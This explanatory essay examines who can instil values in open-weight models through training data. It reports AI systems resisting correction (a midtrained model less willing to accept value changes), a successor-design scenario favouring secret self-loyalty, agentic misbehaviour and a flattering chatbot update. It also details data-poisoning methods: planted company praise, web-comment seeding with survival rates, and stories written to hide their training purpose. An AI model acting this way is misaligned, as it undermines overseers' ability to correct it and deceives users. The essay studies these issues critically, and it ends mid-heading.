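# Who should be allowed to put values into open-weight AI models through training data

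## What does it mean to put values into an open-weight model through its data?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to write answers by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are usually billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

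An open-weight model picks up leanings from the text it learns from, so the people who write or choose that text have some influence over what the model will favour, such as one party's view of immigration or one carmaker over another. Value-laden data is text that someone has written or chosen in order to have that influence.

### From repetition to preference

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example in which a model assigns probabilities to the word that follows "So long and thanks for", with 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". In training, the computer knows which word came next. It scores the model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word (0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9), then slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the score. This makes the right word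 a little more probable and, since the probabilities must add up to one, the other words together a little less probable. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large model is trained on trillions of them.

This procedure does not separate facts from attitudes. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model repeatedly trained on sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with men, even if the training data never states that professors are men. They also judge the mood of a sentence by stopping the text just before the verdict and comparing the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The same simple method can be used to measure a model's leaning.

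In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted praise for companies in the training text of small models and measured the effect. They wrote short questions with answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault for driving on rough roads. They added forty of these to the training text and kept twenty back for testing. For each test question, they compared the probability of the answer praising the favoured company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained without the planted text preferred the favoured company 52.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 63.7 per cent when one token in 100,000 came from the planted text, and to 71.5 per cent at one in 1,000 (all averages over three pairs of companies). Further training on ordinary chat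 examples reduced the last figure to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model given the same training. A very small amount of repeated praise can therefore shift a model's preferences, and later training can remove most of the shift, at least in models far smaller than the ones people use.

### The training stages and who controls them

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous stage. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the sequence for a family of models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

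Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The largest K2 model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. A large share of the documents were synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote them. The developer has only partial control over this stage because it chooses the sources and their proportions, but strangers wrote the web pages, and nobody reads them all at this scale.

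Midtraining continues the same exercise on a smaller, more selective set of documents (1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2 model). The developer picks these documents with a purpose in mind, and each one makes up a larger share of the data than it would in pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "lacks a standard definition", and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, based on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024.

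Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on prompts paired with example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The developer has the most control at this stage because it writes or approves the examples and the scoring. That control lasts until it publishes the weights, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run their own midtraining or post-training. Pretraining remains too expensive for most people.

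Training data puts values into a model even if the developer never thinks about them, so there is no neutral starting point for value-laden data to spoil. The K2 team chose its pretraining mix by predicted benchmark scores rather than politics, but the text in any such mix still has a slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three models whose developers had published the data. Most documents were not political, but among those that were, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of between 1.7 and 6.3. Two language models labelled the documents, and in validation tests they missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance is, if anything, larger. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the data and the stance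 of the models correlated at 0.88. A correlation across eight issues cannot prove that the data caused the models' stances, but the way training works gives good reason to expect that it did.

### Four routes for value-laden data

People who want a model to favour something can get their text into its training data in four ways, which differ mainly in who has to agree to it and who could notice it.

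| Route | Whose agreement it takes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own choice | The developer's alone | The developer's staff; outsiders only if the data is public |
| Curated data offered to developers | The supplier's and the developer's | Both parties; outsiders only if one of them discloses the deal |
| Web seeding | Nobody's knowing agreement | Anyone can read the page, but hardly anyone can tell its purpose or whether a model learned from it |
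| Retraining and republishing a released model | Nobody's, apart from any licence terms | The person who retrained it; others only if that person publishes the data |

The developer's choice is the most powerful of these, since it covers every stage. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, Kasia Odrozek, speaking alongside Baack, argued that every AI dataset is a system of governance because somebody decided what to include and what to filter out. Odrozek recalled an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was pressed on who decides ChatGPT's moral framework. Altman answered, "the person who can overrule these decisions is me".

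Curated data is the only route that requires a second party's informed consent. A supplier assembles a dataset, and a developer decides whether to train on it. Odrozek's example is the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where suppliers choose who may use their data, for what purpose and on what terms. Odrozek was thinking of communities that want to share in the benefits of AI, but a lobby could use the same arrangement to promote its cause, and the developer would have to tell the two apart.

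Web seeding means publishing material online so that models absorb it in training or find it when they search, and governments are among those doing it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often one cheap method, posting automated comments on other people's web pages, would get text into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. Of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got past the filters that developers use to discard poor material. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13 per cent of crawled pages could carry an inserted comment into the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training corpus whose filters they used. Advertisements failed completely, because their text never appears in what the crawler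 saves. These estimates come from a simulation with one developer's filters, and stricter filters would let less through. Regardless of the filters, the site owner decides whether strangers can post, the crawler's operator decides what to collect, and the developer decides what to discard, and none of them need ever learn that the text was planted to influence models. The filters check for spam and poor writing, so well-written propaganda can pass them.

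Retraining starts from a finished model. Someone downloads the weights, trains them further on chosen text, and uploads the result under a new name, as one animal-welfare group has done. This needs very little data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten open-weight models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, written as if by someone who held one particular belief about themselves, for instance that they were incapable. On parts of a questionnaire that the training had not touched, the models' choices moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief. Models with the "incapable" training were also three to six times as likely as models with the opposite training to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer. These were beliefs about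 the self, and political or moral views may behave differently. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the training replies, so a reader skimming the data could easily have missed what it taught.

### What changes once the weights are public

The first three routes also exist for closed models, but publishing a model's weights changes the consequences. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had proved harmful, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but it had no way to reach the copies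 already on other people's machines or see how they were being used. A slant discovered a year after an open-weight model's release therefore stays in circulation.

A model derived from another starts with its parent's weights, and so with any values put into the parent through its data. Further training may weaken those values, as it did with the planted praise for Citroen, or may leave them unchanged. Many derivatives get no further training that would matter. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that three groups that mostly compress and repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. A person who installs one of these copies gets values that neither they nor the repackager chose. Casper and colleagues warn that after several such steps,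 often in different countries, it becomes hard to establish who is accountable for a harmful trait.

An open-weight developer, however, cannot impose its values permanently. Users have already released thousands of text models fine-tuned to switch off the original safeguards, and Casper and colleagues hold that with enough data anyone can undo the safeguards of any model. The same must be true of values. Someone who dislikes what a developer or a lobby has put into an open model can train against it, which no user of a closed model can do in the same way. But they would first have to notice the slant, which is hard to detect from the weights alone because they are a long list of numbers.

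### Open weights and open data

Developers who publish a model's weights do not always publish its training data, and models without published data make up a growing share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose training data the developer had disclosed and made available accounted for 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 but just under 40 per cent in 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, but counting error is unlikely to explain a fall that large. Even *K2-Horizon*, among the most open releases of 2026, includes all its pretraining data but, for the later stages, only the software to regenerate the data.

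In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, released its Open Source AI Definition, which sets out what a developer must reveal before calling a model open. The developer must provide the model's weights, its complete training code and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. This means the developer must fully describe all the data, including its provenance and how they obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it, and list any data that is publicly available or for sale and where to get it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed when volunteers tried out the definition, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

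The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself, partly for practical reasons. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and legal or other protections prevent much Indigenous knowledge from being shared freely. Copyright is the larger obstacle. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum explained that European law lets developers copy protected works to train on them but not republish them, so a duty to release the whole dataset would prevent developers of open models from using material that developers of closed models may lawfully use.

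Critics think this gives up the most important requirement. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the public still cannot reproduce how a model came about, and that the drafters had weakened the requirements so that some existing system could meet them. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's director, replied under Schneier's post that developers must release all the data they can legally share. The Initiative's FAQ does include this requirement for freely shareable data, but the definition itself requires only that developers describe and list data.

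The critics are partly right that a description of value-laden data is not enough. An honest description would expose a dataset supplied by a lobby, since it would include the data's provenance. It would not expose planted web pages, because the developer does not know about them. Ceron and colleagues also needed the documents themselves, not a description, to count how many leaned left or right. Retrained models are harder still to trace. While the definition was being drafted, a long-standing contributor to Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, argued on the Open Source Initiative's forum that someone who fine-tunes a model should have to document only their own additions and point to the base model for the rest. That is reasonable for a hobbyist, but it leaves the base model's data as obscure as before. The definition is a voluntary standard, separate from the disclosure laws that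 some governments have passed.

### The question and its precedents

Developers, governments, companies, advocacy groups and hobbyists can all now put values into models that other people will use, often without those people's knowledge. Which of them should be allowed to, by which routes, and what should they have to disclose? Schoolbooks and encyclopedias are useful comparisons because people turn to them for information rather than argument and seldom know who shaped the text, which has long made them targets for organised groups. Schoolbooks resemble curated data, since a few officials and publishers decide what many children will read. Wikipedia is closer to web seeding, since almost anyone can write in it, and Odrozek recommends it as an example to follow because its rules and disputes are public. Both have had decades to work out rules against partisans and paid writers. The comparison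 is weakest when readers want to check what they are reading, because a parent can look up the suspect page in a textbook and anyone can see a Wikipedia article's edit history, but a language model has no equivalent text to inspect.

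## How did one animal-welfare group train its values into an open model?

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is a small research group, set up in August 2024, that wants future AI systems to care about animals. It retrained Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open-weight models, on a few thousand documents it had generated for the purpose, and put the results online. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes how the group made the documents, what the model learned from them and how much of that it lost in later training.

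CaML did this because of a gap in the training data. In a web summary of the paper, Brazilek and Tidmarsh say there is orders of magnitude less text about the welfare of animals and "digital minds" (AI systems that might have feelings) than about human welfare, and warn that models will come to disregard these beings. They are very likely right that animals get less text, though they give no count. But this doesn't establish how much text on animal welfare there should be, and livestock farmers could also complain that their point of view gets too little text. The evidence on how the gap affects models is mixed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite research suggesting that models may discount animals even more than people do, but in another CaML experiment, two small open models already leaned towards pro-animal answers before the group trained them.

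### Writing the documents

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, wrote the documents in about two hours. For each document, a program filled in a template by drawing at random from four lists: 50 institutions, 40 fields (such as agriculture, urban planning and healthcare), eight document types (including policy memos, research abstracts and news articles) and seven lines of reasoning (such as economic efficiency or legal precedent). These lists alone allow 112,000 combinations. The program also drew a "credibility marker", such as "peer-reviewed" or "meta-analysis".

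The template called for a document citing recent research that showed attention to welfare improves outcomes, and ended with the instruction "Make it authoritative with realistic statistics." It also included a finding for Gemini to use, attributed to researchers at Berkeley, that an AI trained as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant spontaneously comes to empathise with animals and other non-humans. The paper cites no such study. The template contained no real figures either, so Gemini had to invent them. One sample document is a memo to an urban planning commission from a "Dr. Elena Galan". According to the memo, Singapore's Gardens by the Bay reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65 per cent, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a real organisation, produced a meta-analysis of 120 studies.

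In the documents, respected institutions take animal welfare into account and get better results, and phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "optimal outcomes" recur in very different settings. Brazilek and Tidmarsh hoped that a model trained on such text would treat compassion as part of doing a job well. They did not want any explicit pleas to care about animals, since these might only have taught the model to imitate pleas. They found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective.

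The invented Berkeley finding was meant to link compassion to the model's picture of itself as an AI assistant. To test whether this link mattered, the authors trained one model on 5,400 generated documents that included the claim about AI systems, and another on 5,400 that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first model was noticeably more compassionate towards animals than the second. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a summary for AI alignment researchers, calls this "hyperstition", a term for fictions that help to make themselves true.

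### The group's own test

CaML also helped build the test it used to measure the effect. ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), formerly called the Animal Harm Benchmark, has 26 questions, many of them practical. In one, a user wants strategies for moving a colony of foxes out of a city park. In another, a farmer with 1,200 acres of corn asks about the timing, equipment and rules for spraying against aphids. An AI judge passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer considers the animals' interests or offers less harmful alternatives. The score is the average of these results, and a model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly.

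A model can therefore earn points by raising animal welfare with a user who never asked about it, and people disagree about whether an assistant should do that. The disagreement is sharper over customs and religion. *CompassionBench*, CaML's Faunalytics article about its public ranking of commercial models, reports that many models put cultural and religious sensitivity ahead of discussing animal welfare and treats this as a serious problem, but some users would want a model to do so.

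The scores also partly reflect how well a model answers questions of any kind. The base version of Llama scored 10.2 per cent, and ordinary fine-tuning with no animal content raised this to between 17 and 20 per cent.

The judge is a weaker point because it was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which also wrote the documents, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh had not yet compared its marks with those of human experts. It may favour answers that resemble its own writing. When they gave one template to three AI models and trained Llama on 1,000 documents from each, Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7 per cent, against 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 for Grok-4-Fast's. They suggest that Gemini's broader training made its documents better, but a judge's bias towards its own style would explain the result equally well. In a sample marking printed in the paper, the judge passed an answer for being suitably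 humble about the evidence and remarked that its figures, including "40,000 studies", "lend authority". A model trained on documents full of invented statistics could well learn to produce more of them, and this judge might give it higher marks for doing so.

### What the model learned and how much of it lasted

In the main experiment, the researchers trained one copy of Llama on about 2,500 of the documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers about animals. An AI posing as a user wrote the questions, on topics such as yaks on organic farms, and an AI wrote compassionate answers. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary chat examples unrelated to animals, because a developer would do something similar after midtraining.

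| Unrelated examples added | ANIMA score after animal documents | ANIMA score after animal questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large lead in the first row may partly reflect how much more material that copy learned from. Chat training usually counts only the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens here, so the copy trained on chats learned from 0.19 million tokens, while the copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million, or 27 times as many. The content and format differed as well. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a comparison of two whole training procedures. They ruled out the leading questions in the chat set as the cause of the difference, because the documents still came out 7 points ahead with neutrally worded questions.

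Most of that early lead disappeared quickly. The document-trained copy's score fell 29 points after training on the first 2,500 unrelated examples. After 5,000, the half-point difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. The score of the copy trained on questions and answers rose over the same training. The authors suspect this has to do with format differences between their own chat examples and the ordinary ones.

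The paper's claims about durability do not fit these numbers well. The abstract reports that the advantage of documents disappears after 5,000 examples, but the list of contributions includes gains that "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning". The summary for alignment researchers uses "durable" in its title. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many animal advocates write, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that the gap had closed, then in the next sentence call values taught through documents "substantially more durable" than those taught through questions and answers. If anything, the table shows the opposite, because only the document-trained copy declined.

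Another experiment gives the group better support. The control was a Llama trained on documents about urban density from the same pipeline. The authors chose that topic because it is also politically left-wing, so a general drift to the left could not explain any difference. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7 per cent and the control 44.8 per cent. So the documents had an effect that 5,000 examples did not remove, though questions and answers might have done as well by that point. Commercial developers use far more than 5,000 examples in post-training, but they could also use far more documents.

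All of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers also ran many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the weaker findings may be flukes, although the 11-point gap (p ≈ 0.001) would probably survive a correction. More worryingly, they repeated the test 30 times on the same trained models, which shows how much the answers vary but not how much the result would vary if they trained the model again. Two models given roughly the same treatment in different experiments scored 55.7 and 52.2, a gap far larger than the paper's standard error of 0.3 points.

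The order of training may also matter. Midtraining normally happens before a model is turned into an assistant, but both experiments started from a Llama that Meta had already made into one. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest this difference may explain why a larger study, which started from models without assistant training, found that the effects of midtraining did survive later fine-tuning.

### Side effects on people and users

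The animal documents also seem to have made the model kinder to people. The team asked a separate set of questions, such as how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office. The animal-welfare model showed more compassion than the urban-density control (p = 0.007), and the difference remained after a short round of fine-tuning (p = 0.009). The team concludes that the training strengthened a general concept of compassion, on the grounds that the documents never mentioned humans. But one of its own sample documents, a news story about technology companies, praises "welfare-conscious" AI without mentioning animals, and the summary for alignment researchers gives "happier people" as an example of the good outcomes in the documents. A model could have learned from such text that welfare in general is good. The answers were also hard to score reliably because both models often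 produced gibberish.

Later summaries overstate this finding. In a post for animal advocates, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report an 11-point gain on the questions about people, but the paper gives that figure for ANIMA and gives no percentages for the human questions. The group's earlier experiments on other beings vary widely in strength. When CaML asked about an invented creature called the Pardimulon, an untrained Llama named it as the main sufferer in 9 of 20 answers and the trained one in 19 of 20. When it asked about a scenario involving digital minds, answers that considered their wellbeing rose only from 5 to 9 out of 50. CaML calls this "excellent evidence" on its *News* page, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

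A less welcome change was that the model deferred less to its users, for instance when asked how an AI should handle conflicting instructions from different people. It was also more reluctant to accept deals that would alter its values, in either direction. Brazilek and Tidmarsh write that the data seems to make models less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct them. They think this would be desirable in a model that had absorbed good values early in training and harmful in one that had started with hostile values. They consider the hostile case much less likely, but leave open whether the effect is good or bad on balance. A standard test of corrigibility showed no change (0.365 without the documents and 0.367 with them), and they acknowledge that the two results may conflict. Developers who want a kinder model might not want a less obedient one, so they would need to know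 about this before accepting such data. Yet according to the post for animal advocates, the training does not affect "user helpfulness". In the paper, the urban-density control did significantly better than the animal-welfare model at giving practical recommendations, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh wonder whether the animal-welfare model avoids questions that could involve harm to animals.

### What CaML disclosed

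CaML put its documents, its questions and answers and its trained models on Hugging Face, and the paper includes the template. The paper also names most of the funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy (with Macroscopic Ventures), but not "several private donors". The sums are small. In an earlier appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, CaML reported having received $45,000 and asked for $159,000 for a year's work. Only about $10,000 of the requested money was for data generation, which was to include 1.2 million documents. CaML also told donors in the appeal that its gains persist after typical fine-tuning, which the paper's results only partly support.

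Brazilek and Tidmarsh discuss honesty mainly in response to a practical objection that smarter models will recognise the documents as synthetic and ignore them. They reply that models respond even to obviously synthetic text, so nobody needs to deceive a model about the purpose of the training. They add that developers already shape models openly in post-training, often with synthetic conversations presented as if they were real. This addresses the worry about deceiving models but not the risk to users, since a model trained on the invented Berkeley finding might repeat it to them as fact. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite research in which this kind of training made models believe fictional facts, but they report no test of whether their own model believed the ones in their documents.

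In the paper's acknowledgements, CaML warns that the same method can instil undesirable values. It calls for audits of pretraining data, "transparent disclosure of pretraining interventions" and "multi-stakeholder processes" to decide which values go in. The group has largely followed its own advice on disclosure, but the paper gives only the group's own reasons for choosing animal compassion and describes no wider consultation. In their Effective Altruism Forum post, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also urge AI companies to filter their training data because hostile commercial and political actors are trying to influence models. Such a filter would need a way to distinguish a hostile actor's authoritative-looking reports from CaML's.

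### Stories for labs and advice for advocates

In March 2026 CaML and Sentient Futures, another group concerned with AI and non-human welfare, announced a competition with $5,000 in prizes for stories and essays about AI systems that protect animals, digital minds and other sentient beings. Entrants could have a language model write their entries. The organisers planned to compile the best pieces into packets of midtraining data and offer them openly to AI labs. Their dataset of the six winners, *Selected Stories*, was available before the public announcement to people who agreed to keep it confidential until 1 June 2026 and use it only for work such as research or fine-tuning.

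A lab that accepts such a packet knows what it is getting. But the competition also uses web seeding: its website, *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, describes the pieces as "Published to the open web to shape AI training data". Its guidance tells writers not to mention training data, AI influence or the project, so that each piece can "stand alone as genuine, publishable writing". A developer whose crawler has saved one of the stories as plain text therefore doesn't see the explanation of its purpose that visitors to the site can see.

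Anuar Kiryataim Contreras Malagón, an independent researcher, argued that the organisers' scoring method would select the wrong stories. The site scores each piece with a "compassion probe", which measures how strongly the text activates a pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B that CaML associates with compassion. Five machine-written pieces scored between 25 and 50, while two by a human scored about 21 and 22. The second-highest entry on the site at the time was a 251-word text that kept repeating words like "compassion" and "suffering" and contained no concrete images. Contreras Malagón concluded that a collection chosen by this score would train models to sound compassionate but not to reason about compassion. The comparison covered only seven texts, and Contreras Malagón wrote both of the human ones, so their lower scores may reflect one person's style. The repetitive entry near the top is better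 evidence that the probe responds to vocabulary. CaML describes the probe as a supplement to human judgement.

CaML has also studied how advocates should phrase text that models may learn from. It wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages on animal topics, with the passages in each pair differing in one feature of style. It then trained two small models on 100 passages at a time and measured how much probability they gave to pro-animal answers. Moral vocabulary, storytelling, descriptions of severe harm and a sense of immediacy raised this probability in both models, while hedging and concrete sensory detail lowered it. CaML therefore advises advocates to assert a position rather than only describe a scene, and to avoid hedging.

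The evidence for that advice is thin. Training one of the two models on passages with the recommended features mostly left it less favourable to animals than it had been before any training. The advice also seems inconsistent with the group's own document generator, which was deliberately designed to leave out moral demands. Following it could also make the writing worse for human readers, because CaML has in mind texts such as Wikipedia edits, news articles and policy briefs, where readers use hedges to judge how sure the writer is.

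### Interest from developers

Brazilek and Tidmarsh do not expect AI companies to use their existing documents, but they hope the experiment will encourage companies to generate better ones. CaML told donors that employees of several frontier labs were interested in its techniques but were too busy to act and had no good way of measuring compassion. On CaML's *What Others Say* page, an unnamed employee of a frontier lab writes that the group is helping to develop a benchmark for how compassionate Anthropic's model, Claude, is towards animals. Another expects "at least some labs" to adopt the approach if CaML can show that it works. Because these endorsements are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how much influence these employees have. The group's news page, which runs to April 2026, does not mention any developer having trained on CaML's data.

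ANIMA has had more success than the documents. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts it in a public collection of AI model tests that any developer can run. A developer that tuned its models to score well on ANIMA would adopt CaML's view of how an assistant should treat animals without using any of CaML's training data.

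## How far can training data shift a model's values, and does the shift last?

CaML used one small model and a few thousand documents. Other researchers have tried the same idea with more text and larger models, mostly to make AI systems honest and safe rather than kind to animals.

### Planting a value in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn bad behaviour partly from the many articles and stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. One model's documents showed AI systems choosing a harmful action in a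 high-stakes decision, and the other's showed them choosing a good one.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

| Training text | Harmful choices in scenarios like those in the documents | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
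|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is partly due to practice, because the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents for each of those scenarios. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is more impressive, since no document covered those scenarios. But the same AI model wrote all the scenarios in the same two-option format, so the result may not apply to how a model behaves in real work.

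Much of the effect survived post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, a much tougher test than CaML's 5,000 chat examples. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the safety part of the post-training dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, and hardly touched deception or power-seeking, so little of it trained against what the model had learned from the documents.

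After post-training, the model trained on documents about harmful AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already seen a lot of it. If so, people who plant text early in training can't even be sure whether it will make the finished model behave better or worse.

### Explaining the values before showing them

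A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed midtraining a model on documents that discuss the spec before fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour. The examples alone often fit several motives, and the documents are meant to determine which one the model learns.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Li and colleagues' experiments on six models as closely as the published materials allowed. One set of documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. The fine-tuning examples simply favoured cream cheese. If the method works, the same examples should make a model trained on the first set keener on affordable things and a model trained on the second keener on America.

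The documents might also have this effect without any help from the examples, so Baines and colleagues subtracted it. For a trait T, such as pro-American sentiment, they calculated:

[T(documents and examples) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Of the twelve results, across six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo showed the largest effect for affordability and practically none for America, while Llama showed the reverse. In three models, the America documents produced more pro-American sentiment without the cream-cheese examples than with them. So the documents shifted values, but often by repetition alone, and the finer control that Li and colleagues wanted varied between models. A lobby that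 only wanted to make a model more pro-American would not need that control.

Baines and colleagues also tested how well the method protects a model against later examples that contradict the spec. They measured how often models behaved harmfully when acting as agents that carry out tasks on their own. After training on spec documents and good examples, Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, misbehaved in 6 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 31 per cent when they replaced 2 per cent of the examples with contradictory ones, and to 67 per cent, the same as before any of this training, when they replaced 20 per cent. The documents did offer some protection, since without them 2 per cent of contradictory examples produced a rate of 65 per cent. Qwen3, a model of the same size from the same company, returned to its starting level only when 80 per cent of the examples were contradictory.

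Li and colleagues' own results had looked more reassuring. But Baines and colleagues point out that the relevant graph starts at a misbehaviour rate of about 50 per cent, although the same paper elsewhere gives 5 per cent for the same condition. A model that starts so close to its worst level looks robust because it has little room to get worse.

### The ship-dispatch experiment

For their main experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a world of sea traders to minimise interference from the model's existing knowledge. An AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews either by following a Charter, which never mentions price, or by maximising profit, which means picking the crew with the lowest total quote. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages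 that year has priority, and further rules settle ties.

The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of synthetic memos, incident reports, newspaper articles and similar texts about clerks who follow the Charter. After some ordinary training as an assistant, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of dispatch decisions. In every example, the crew the Charter selects was also the cheapest, so the model could learn the task without learning whether the motive was to follow the Charter or to minimize cost. They then tested the model on voyages where the two motives lead to different crews. On average, the Charter's crew for these voyages cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest.

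The model chose the Charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a copy trained on unrelated documents. A copy trained on documents about profit-maximising clerks chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The method had worked very well up to this point.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, except that in 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) the two motives conflicted and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The share of decisions that followed the Charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. Smaller models from Google's Gemma family lost the value just as thoroughly.

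| Model | Unrelated documents | Charter documents | Charter documents, then 164 contrary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 22% | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 43% | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 37% | 90% | 13% |

(The percentages are the share of decisions that followed the Charter. The smallest model had 50 million tokens of midtraining and the other two had 190 million.)

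I'd expect most readers to find the 2 per cent startling, but it is less strange than it looks.

The other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 showed the model what to do when the Charter and the price conflict. In this experiment, those 164 direct demonstrations influenced the model more than 190 million tokens of description did.

The reverse experiment had a less one-sided result. After training on 164 examples that favoured the Charter, the profit-trained GLM model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. Baines and colleagues call this a reversal too, but the model still picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's choice, which it picked 38 per cent of the time.

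This means that someone who later fine-tunes an open-weight model may be able to override a planted value with very little data, and without intending to. A firm that fine-tuned a purchasing assistant on its own records could remove a planted concern for treating suppliers fairly if a few of those records showed the buyer taking the lowest bid. People who run the model as published still get the planted value at full strength.

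These results may not generalise. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once per condition, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. The contrary examples also came from the same task they used to test the model. Compassion or patriotism can show up in thousands of situations, and 164 examples from one of them might not change the model's behaviour in the others.

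### What a model professes and what it does

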